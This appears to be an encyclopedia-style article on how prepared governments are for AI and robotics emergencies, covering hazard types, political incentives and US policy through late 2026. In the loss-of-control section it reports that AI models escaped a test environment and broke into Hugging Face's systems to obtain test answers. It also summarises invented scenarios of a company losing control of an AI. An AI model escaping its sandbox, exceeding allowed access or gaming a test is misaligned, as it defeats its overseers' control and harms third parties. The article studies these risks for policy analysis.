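# Government Preparedness for the Dangers of Advanced Robotics and AI

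## What it means for a government to be prepared

Government preparedness for advanced AI and robotics means having, before an emergency, the plans, powers, people, tools and practice needed to detect trouble, respond and recover. Possible emergencies range from a cyberattack by criminals using AI to a fleet of driverless taxis suddenly stopping across a city. Many researchers, think tanks and official commissions say governments are not ready for them. A recent British example is *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, which the Institute for Government, a London think tank, addressed to Andy Burnham's government in December 2026.

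A capability is one thing a government can do to one target, such as ordering a company to switch off a fleet of robots. Capacity is how much of that capability a particular government has. For example, a transport ministry may have the legal power to give the order but nobody on duty at night who knows whom to call.

### The claim in three parts

The claim that governments are unprepared is too vague to test because it combines three claims: that governments have not foreseen the hazards, that they lack the means to respond, and that they would not act in time. A government can be prepared in one of these respects but not in another.

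Foresight is the easiest to check because it produces documents. Many countries keep a risk register, an official list of national risks usually ranked by likelihood and impact, and it either includes AI or does not. When a UN scientific panel published its first assessment of AI on 1 July 2026, the Secretary-General announced that a copy was going to every government and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). But receiving a report shows little foresight. Useful foresight requires officials to have worked out how an emergency would unfold, who would notice it first and who would then be responsible for dealing with it.

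To respond to the dangers of advanced robotics and AI, a government needs laws that let officials intervene, staff who understand the systems, contacts inside the companies, and money. Researchers can check most of this by reading statutes and counting staff positions.

Timing is the hard part of preparedness. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. This forecast concerns international rules rather than emergency response, but if it is right, warnings alone will not move governments. There is also a reasonable case for moving slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work,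 while those who wait for firm data leave society exposed.

A government can be prepared before it has legislated. While it waits for enough evidence to justify a law, it can train staff, rehearse its response, and agree on escalation thresholds, the conditions under which it will treat an incident as an emergency. It is fairer to judge whether a government is acting in time by these preparations than by whether it has already regulated.

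### Prevention, detection, response and recovery

Emergency managers divide their work into stages. Prevention makes an emergency less likely or less severe. Detection means finding out that something is going wrong and what it is. Response limits the harm while it is happening, and recovery restores services and repairs the damage. Detection may be unusually hard with AI because the first signs of trouble could look like an ordinary outage or break-in.

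Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different division (resist, absorb, recover, adapt) and apply it to a cyberattack. Two-step logins and regular checks for software flaws make a break-in harder. If one happens, operators cut off the infected parts of the network while backup systems keep essential services going. They then rebuild from copies stored offline and report the incident so that others can learn from it.

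A government can have good prevention rules and still respond poorly to an emergency, because prevention and response require different things. Prevention rules mostly bind companies. A legislature writes them, and a regulator checks compliance over months, largely through documents. In an emergency, the government itself must act within hours. It needs the authority to act on incomplete information, people who have practised together, and communications that still work. A country could have the strictest testing law in the world but no official with the power to order a shutdown outside office hours. Successful prevention can even hide this weakness by averting the emergencies that would reveal it.

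Governments can also be better at responding to harm than at preventing it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that this is true of many governance frameworks, after reviewing cases of deepfakes and digital interference in elections. In one of those cases, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. Courts and fixed procedures make it possible to hold a vote again, but there is no equivalent remedy when a fault is spreading through hospitals or power stations by the minute.

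During recovery, one service's readiness depends on another's. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. They also found little concrete evidence that any particular resilience measure works against AI harms, and most of their examples come from other kinds of disaster. A government that completes every item on such a list has followed reasonable advice, but the measures are not proven to protect it.

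### Four classes of hazard

**Misuse** is harm that someone intends. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His claim leaves open whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. Governments are already partly prepared for misuse because police forces and cyber agencies deal with human attackers.

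**Accidents** happen when a system fails without anyone intending harm. The United Nations panel gives the example of a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement about intravenous insecticides. Preparing for accidents depends mainly on detecting them, because an error like this harms one patient at a time and a health ministry would learn of the pattern only if clinics had somewhere to report it.

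**Loss of control**, strictly defined, means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No recorded case meets this definition. In the closest public case, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. OpenAI later paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The episode is good evidence that models can escape a test environment its builders considered highly isolated. But because the models had been set to attack computer systems, with some of their usual restraints reduced, it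 is poor evidence that AI systems turn on people unprompted.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree sharply about how likely the full version is, with some considering it implausible and others thinking outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. They judged that AI systems at the time could not cause it, but their evidence stops before December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in.

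**Mass failure or hijacking** involves many robots or vehicles going wrong together. Suppose a taxi company sends a faulty update to every driverless car it runs in a city, and the cars stop where they are, some of them blocking ambulance routes. An intruder with the company's credentials could do the same on purpose, or cause worse harm. A similar failure occurred in July 2024, when a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Bengio and colleagues describe an equivalent weakness in AI, where a few models underpin applications in many sectors and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Mass failure of robots or vehicles differs because the machines have weight and speed, and responders may have to deal with hundreds of them at once.

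These classes overlap. A hijacked fleet is also a case of misuse, and an accident can create a weakness that an attacker exploits. It is still useful to separate them because a government may be well prepared for one and have no preparations for another.

### Where the technology stands

As of December 2026, the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, are advancing faster than most official documents about them are updated. In July the United Nations panel reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for such systems, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel also reported that the best score on FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

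The spread of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight, matters more for emergencies. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour. A year later, the best agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Robotics lags behind other areas of AI, and the United Nations panel lists interaction with physical systems among AI's remaining weaknesses. Still, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and developers have begun to build general-purpose models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. As more robots run on the same models, they will share those models' strengths and faults.

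### Ready to use AI, or ready for its dangers

The best-known early statement that a government was unprepared came from the leaders of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created through its 2019 defence legislation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, written for the commission's 2021 final report, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The statement mixed two meanings of "prepared", the ability to defend the country and the ability to compete with others.

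Defending against the dangers of AI is a different task from competing with other countries to develop it. The commission worried mainly about rival states, above all China. Schmidt and Work listed the threats as disinformation, AI-powered cyberattacks and cheap drones with AI software, used by hostile states, criminals or terrorists. They did not mention accidents or loss of control in their letter. Their remedies included $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories and a new Technology Competitiveness Council, which The Hill's *US 'unprepared' to defend against new AI threats, report finds* described as a White House body under the vice president. These measures are suited to competing with rivals and would do little to help an official stop a malfunctioning system that American engineers had built. The commissioners also included representatives of Google, Microsoft,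 Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to The Hill, and such firms stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

Schmidt and Work complained that the government was a long way from being "AI-ready", by which they meant that it was slow to adopt the technology. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be AI-ready by 2025. Most published rankings of "AI readiness" use the term in much the same way, and score countries on factors such as digital infrastructure, skills and national strategies. The United Nations panel criticises standard measures of AI capacity for counting inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions. A high score on such measures does not show whether a government could contain an accident.

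Employing engineers helps a government both use AI and prepare for its dangers, and Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. But using AI can also make a government more vulnerable. A ministry that runs its benefit payments on one company's model is an advanced user, and if that model fails, it is more exposed than a ministry that still works on paper.

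Measures of readiness for danger are scarcer, and some record only opinion. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It measures the respondents' confidence, which may have little to do with how their governments would perform.

### From rival states to the technology itself

Over the next five years, the focus of the debate shifted from what enemies might do with AI to what AI might do whoever uses it. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues were more guarded about governments than the American commission and made no policy recommendations. They wrote that the best systems improve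 noticeably from month to month while major laws take years, that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity, and that others may not yet appreciate the scale of the change. They also wrote that managing a loss of control over AI could require substantial preparation, even though its likelihood, nature and timing remain uncertain.

The 40-member UN panel went further in July 2026. The General Assembly had limited it to non-military matters, so its report does not cover the drones and weapons that concerned the 2021 commission. The panel found that institutions developed to oversee static models, with a human approving each step, do not fit AI agents that act in the world by themselves. It called on governments to "build preparedness", starting by working more closely with the operators of critical infrastructure. It also wrote that most governments in advanced economies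 lack the technical staff to keep up, and cited a UN trade body's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

These two verdicts are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, at least two other panel members served as senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma. Both documents also review existing research, so they can show that specialists from many countries share a concern about institutions, but they don't test how any government behaves in an emergency.

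### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, mostly from economics and political science, can explain why officials might put off preparing, but finding out whether they did requires checking what governments have done. Plans, laws and risk registers are the best evidence about foresight and legal powers, although they record intentions, and a well-written plan may still fail early in an emergency. Budgets and staff numbers show whether a government has the money and people to carry out its plans.

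Judging whether a government would act in time requires evidence of how it behaves. Tabletop exercises let observers watch officials make decisions under some pressure in an invented crisis, but the designers choose the crisis and everyone knows it will end within hours. Real incidents are stronger evidence, but the record is short, and in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, companies detected and contained the problem, so it reveals little about the state. Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles already in use show how authorities handle machines that can injure people, though so far mostly a few at a time. Only older hazards such as steam boilers, nuclear power and pandemics offer complete histories, from early warnings through disaster to reform, and their value as evidence depends on how closely AI resembles them.

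## Why governments might prepare too little

Officials can take a danger seriously and still do little about it. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have several explanations for this, most of which they developed for floods, pollution or nuclear power before anyone applied them to AI. Some concern law and explain why rules come late. Others concern money and attention, and would hold even in a country with excellent laws.

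### Technology that outruns the law

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The argument that this leaves governments unprepared assumes that the abilities of AI systems change within months, and that governments respond mainly through legislatures, regulators and courts, which take years. If both are true, the rules in force will suit an earlier generation of machines. Some situations will have no rules, and other rules will be obsolete, such as a traffic code that assigns every duty to a driver when the car has no driver.

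Both premises are sound, but they show only that law comes late, not that it comes too late to work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that looks back over four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes rules that lagged behind innovation and then caught up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Campaigners for controls often lost at first, then won as the damage grew and engineers showed that cleaner designs were affordable. The article cautions that catching up works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Smog builds up over years, but a fault that spread in an afternoon through every product built on one AI model would leave no time for the law to catch up.

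The pacing problem also only partly explains poor preparation for emergencies. A government can train staff and rehearse its response before it passes new laws, so slow lawmaking does not explain a failure to do either.

### Too early to know, too late to act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage that Adam Thierer, an American advocate of light regulation, quotes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

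The dilemma is better treated as separate from the pacing problem, although Thierer regards it as, in a sense, the same problem restated. A legislature that could pass a law in a day would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to put in the law.

An AI system can become harder to remove the longer a public service relies on it. A health service, for example, can easily drop an AI scheduling tool during the trial month. Five years later, the clerks who knew the old system have left, and the service can't switch the tool off without cancelling operations, even if the tool has turned out to be dangerous.

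Collingridge proposed ways out of his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted governments to favour choices they could correct cheaply. That meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, avoiding high fixed costs, and continuing to look for errors long after adoption. This approach loses economies of scale. The health service, for example, would have to pay for a second scheduling system and staff to run it, even in years when it needs neither.

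The dilemma is also weaker for some hazards than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that governments have often managed new technologies well when they caused harm in familiar ways. This is encouraging for robots. A driverless car is a new machine, but it injures a pedestrian in the same way as an ordinary car, and engineers have measured speed, weight and braking distance for a century. The dilemma is stronger for general-purpose AI. The article lists artificial intelligence among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities and the risks depend on how people use them. Rules that apply to whatever is called AI therefore restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

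### What only the developers know

To plan for a failure, officials need to know what a system can do, how it has misbehaved in testing and who relies on it. Developers hold most of this information, and they may lose customers or face lawsuits and regulation if they disclose it. So unless the law requires them to report it, a government will probably get less information than it needs, and get it late.

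Collingridge also worried about a few experts dominating a research field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings became the basis for an official limit on safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Kehoe was also medical director of the company that made the lead additive for petrol. His dominance mattered even if he was honest, because officials had few other experts to ask.

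Governments learn some things from developers' voluntary disclosures and from outsiders, but neither source is much use to an official who has to decide beforehand which emergencies to rehearse. Developers have reasons to talk, because they want the state's help against thieves and foreign spies, and because a disaster at one firm would bring suspicion on all of them. But they choose the timing and the detail of what they disclose. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim's own staff caught the intruding models, and OpenAI then published an account. But a victim can raise the alarm only once the harm has begun.

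### Rivals and national champions

Suppose two governments each believe that falling behind the other in AI would be worse than suffering an accident. Each will then avoid any measure that might slow its own developers, although both would be safer if both were careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a government that is careful on its own gives its rival an advantage.

There is plenty of evidence that governments think this way. Chorev and Predd observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that Washington and Beijing have both made global AI leadership a strategic imperative. Collingridge thought that competition between states also impairs judgement. In Genus and Stirling's account of his view, once everyone assumes a particular technology is the future, rivals compete only to build it faster and stop examining the alternatives.

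The conflict is worse when a government backs a national AI company with money, contracts or political favour. If the company's main model started to fail in dangerous ways just before an export deal, the minister who could order it offline might also be the one who had promised voters that the company would make the country a leader in AI. Shutting it down would lose public money and send business to a foreign rival, so the minister would find the order harder to give than an official with no stake in the company. At least one crisis exercise has put players in this position, and a later section describes what they did.

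Rivalry can also push a government to prepare. A state that fears a hostile AI-assisted cyberattack has good reason to strengthen its power stations and train responders, and those measures help against accidents too. The fear of falling behind rivals is a strong argument against testing rules that delay a product's release, but a weak explanation for neglecting emergency response, because telephone lists, reserve engineers and drills don't slow developers down. It explains that neglect better where officials fear that preparing in public would make their own industry look dangerous.

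### The arithmetic of a quiet term

Electoral incentives could cause neglect even if officials knew the risk exactly. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

If a country faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, its expected loss is $2 billion a year. A preparedness programme that cut that loss by a fifth would save $400 million a year on average, so the country should be willing to pay up to that amount each year for it.

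The government, however, serves for four years. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of a full term without a disaster is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92 per cent. In that case, ministers who pay the full price will have spent $1.6 billion on protection against a disaster that did not happen. If they had spent the money on schools instead, nobody would have been worse off by election day.

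The programme's success is almost as hard for voters to see. If it makes a disaster less likely, the yearly chance falls from 2 to 1.6 per cent, and the chance of a term without a disaster rises from 92.2 to 93.8 per cent, a change no voter could notice. If it makes a disaster less severe, voters who live through one see the $80 billion of damage but not the $20 billion that the programme prevented. The country outlasts its governments, however, and without the programme it is slightly more likely than not to suffer at least one such disaster over 35 years.

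Nobody knows the true yearly chance of an AI disaster. If it were 0.2 per cent, the justified budget would fall to $40 million. The budget would rise if the $100 billion left out deaths, or if the country would pay extra to avoid ruin. In each case, the government's interest would still differ from the country's as long as disasters are rare. This conclusion assumes that voters reward what they see and that ministers respond to that.

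### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested that assumption on natural disasters in the United States, using county records across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Federal accounts showed how much the federal government spent in each county and through which programme. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and spending on flood defences, fire-service training and earthquake planning as preparedness. A separate database recorded the damage from storms, floods, fires and other natural events.

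They then estimated this relationship:

*vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share*

Vote share is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election, which keeps the largest sums from dominating the results. The county effect accounts for permanent differences between counties, such as Florida counties' exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect for national swings. The coefficients *b* and *c* then measure whether the party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there than usual.

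Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and not statistically significant. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as removing debris.

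Federal spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations for the voters' indifference and rejected most of them. Short memories did not explain it, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Confusion about which president deserved the credit did not explain it either, since voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one term. Voters responded no more to large projects than to small ones.

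Healy and Malhotra used the same data to estimate what preparedness was worth. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single four-year cycle. Flood walls keep working after that, so they added the savings from later cycles, allowing for 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, and reached a total of about $15 saved per dollar.

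The $15 figure does not transfer to AI, though people often quote it when arguing for preparing for other dangers. It is an average, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. It also covers only damage to property and crops. Most important, when they separated out spending meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training for firefighters, they found no clear additional effect on damage. The measured savings came from other preparedness spending, the category that includes flood works. Much of a government's spending to prepare for an AI emergency would go to staff, plans and practice for responding to one. Such spending may save lives, but this study can't be used to estimate its value.

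The voting results also have limits. Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them, so relief and votes would be somewhat correlated even if relief won no votes. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote, but an analysis of past records cannot rule out every other cause. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the botched first days better than the money that came later. If so, responding competently early in a crisis can help a government stay in power, and that takes preparation.

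### Whether voters dislike preparedness or fail to see it

Healy and Malhotra called voters "myopic". Later researchers have questioned the word, and some of them the finding behind it.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, accept this pattern and show that it can arise without voters being foolish. In their mathematical model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They know for certain that the incumbent spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect most incumbents and would punish one who spent more. The reason is probably distrust. If a mayor suddenly proposes an expensive sea wall, a sensible voter may suspect that the mayor's family or friends will profit from the contract. AI contracts invite the same suspicion, particularly when the companies that describe the danger also sell the protection.

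A more direct challenge comes from Bechtel and Mannino's *Ready When the Big One Comes* (2021), which asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government gives. People who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than people who hadn't, but support rose when respondents learned that a measure was effective or cheap.

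In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) reported a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent the reverse. They also described to respondents imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more spending on disasters. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. Because people may not vote the way they tell pollsters they would, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Of the 11 disaster preparedness measures they found that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections since 1990, voters approved 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all measures put forward by legislatures.

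These results contradict the 2009 study less than they appear to. Both can be right if voters value preparedness when they know about it but seldom hear about it. Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted given what they already knew. Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether each governor had raised spending on prevention or relief, and voters likewise read about a proposal on the ballot paper. Outside those settings, television crews film the arrival of relief money, but hardly anyone reports on a reinforced levee that holds.

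Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, who cite the study, the legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Officials who expect no credit for preparing will not publicize it, so voters will not give them credit for it.

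Neglect also varies over time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency spent an average of about $2 billion a year on reducing hazards between 2015 and 2024, according to Rumbach's *Hazard mitigation is back, baby*. The annual total ranged from $704 million in 2016 to $3.6 billion in 2023, then fell sharply in 2025. Swings that large within a decade seem to reflect changes in federal policy more than fixed habits of voters.

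All of this research concerns familiar hazards, mostly storms, floods and disease. The visibility problem is probably worse for AI, because few voters could picture an AI emergency team as easily as a levee, and a government may want to keep parts of the team's work secret from attackers. These surveys did not measure whether the public would support such a team if ministers explained it.

### The case for waiting

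Waiting makes sense for a government when better information is coming, when little harm will occur in the meantime, and when an early choice would be hard to undo. A legislature that wrote detailed AI safety rules in 2015 would have designed them for programs that recognised faces or recommended films, so they would have been little help with agents that write software and move money.

Early rules can also entrench an error, as the limit on lead exposure did, or miss their target. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how legislators tried to ban cloning with definitions so clumsy that researchers easily worked around them. A government also may not need new rules. A road-safety regulator that can recall cars with faulty brakes can recall cars with faulty driving software, and courts can award damages to people those cars hit.

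Thierer has built a general theory of policy on such points. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and restrict them only when there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, through the courts, existing consumer law, industry standards and public education. His theory allows preparation that helps people and institutions cope, as long as inventors do not have to wait for permission.

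Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a partly similar position through different reasoning in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They oppose policies that try to confine powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because concentration creates single points of failure. They favour resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They support measures such as early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

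Their forecast of slow adoption is a weaker reason to wait than it first appears. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, though they would answer that greater ability does not guarantee wider use. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their argument, because it happened during a company's internal test. AI can therefore cause harm before hospitals and banks adopt it.

Relying on existing agencies can also leave gaps. A road-safety regulator can recall a car, but it has no authority over a general-purpose model used in the car, a hospital's records and a bank's fraud checks. If that model fails, several agencies can each adapt competently and still leave nobody in charge. Chorev and Predd also warn against waiting for clarity. They write that policymakers could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine,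 yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. These examples were chosen in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the predicted crises that never happened. Still, they show that timely information can do little good if nobody has turned it into a plan.

The conditions that justify waiting apply much more to a licensing law than to a rehearsal. A licensing law binds companies for years, creates groups with an interest in keeping it, and may rest on a wrong guess about the technology. If a rehearsal proves useless, the government has lost a few days of officials' time and can cancel the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept most preparation of this kind, and Thierer's principles do not rule it out, so officials can't cite either position as the reason they have never held a rehearsal. The two positions are most likely to differ on compulsory incident reporting.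 Narayanan and Kapoor want it, while under Thierer's approach a government would need evidence of serious harm before imposing a new duty on companies, and some of that evidence would have to come from the reports.

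## What official plans and laws cover

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that make some AI developers report serious incidents to the authorities. Plans for how officials should respond to such reports are much rarer. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, finds no federal plan in the United States for what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Reviewers have found similar gaps in Britain and China, although the two countries have very different laws.

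### Three invented emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how US federal officials would find out about three hypothetical emergencies and what they could then do.

One emergency begins when an AI company lets its newest model do much of the company's research, and progress speeds up tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because it fears a less careful competitor. Some alarmed employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call, and the company soon loses control of the system.

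In another case, a company has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready, and a foreign state steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. In the remaining case, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

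Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage, from companies' reporting to the government's response. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability during development, outside a formal test, had no duty to tell anyone. If a junior official heard of it, it was unclear whom to tell. A senior official might not see why software that speeds up AI research is a security threat, and might drop the matter. If the warning reached the top, officials had few agreed responses to choose from. Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* similarly criticizes the order for telling agencies to test models for dangerous abilities without saying what the government should do if a test found one.

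Wasil and colleagues sketched the government's first 48 hours of response to the runaway research project. It would halt development, secure the weights, and gather AI and national security experts. If the weights had already escaped, they thought the government could do little, since nobody can take back a file that strangers have copied. Governments can therefore prepare for those emergencies mostly by preventing them.

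Their ten recommendations included regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based at the companies, an emergency preparedness office, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

The scenarios rest on contested assumptions, including that AI could rapidly speed up its own development and that developers might be unable to control an AI agent's goals. Wasil and colleagues defended these assumptions as plausible but not certain. Anyone who rejects them will worry less about the runaway project, but the missing hotline and the unclear chain of responsibility would still matter in an ordinary cyberattack.

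### What Washington has added since

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting duties. Federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies add AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the centre as a joint project of the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies. Both ideas would help against hackers. But cyber playbooks are mostly written for cases where there is an intruder and a network to disconnect, so they would help less if a model failed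 by itself or a company lost control of its own research.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also concentrates on cybersecurity. The earliest of the order's tasks listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, due by 2 July, were to protect the computer systems of the military and other national security bodies. The order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and decide which to repair first.

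The order encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days would let officials test a model and warn power companies about flaws it can exploit. Early access would not by itself help with a failure inside a developer's own laboratory, where the Hugging Face break-in started. Developers can also decline to provide it. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concludes that federal leverage under the order rests on "incentives and partnership rather than compulsion".

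On 29 September the White House announced another voluntary arrangement, an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Five days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, so the task force does not include the head of the agency that manages disasters.

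The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, the task force set up protocols, committees and a study of AI risks, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael of the Pentagon agreed to build a system for companies to give early warning of break-ins and other problems. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One goal is for companies to hire external safety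 auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Several of the 2024 recommendations now have partial counterparts. The reporting system could serve some of the hotline's functions, and the task force could settle which agency is responsible for what. These substitutes are weaker than what Wasil and colleagues wanted. They proposed government inspectors with privileged access, but under the accord the companies hire the auditors. They also proposed a permanent office, but the task force has a deadline. The written response plans and drills are still missing from the public record.

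Congress could make promises legally binding. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. This would be a strong power to keep a model off the market, but it would do less about a model that thousands of businesses already use. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The administration's own proposals for legislation, from March 2026, have other priorities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce among their main topics, and does not mention emergencies.

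### Britain's slow-moving risk

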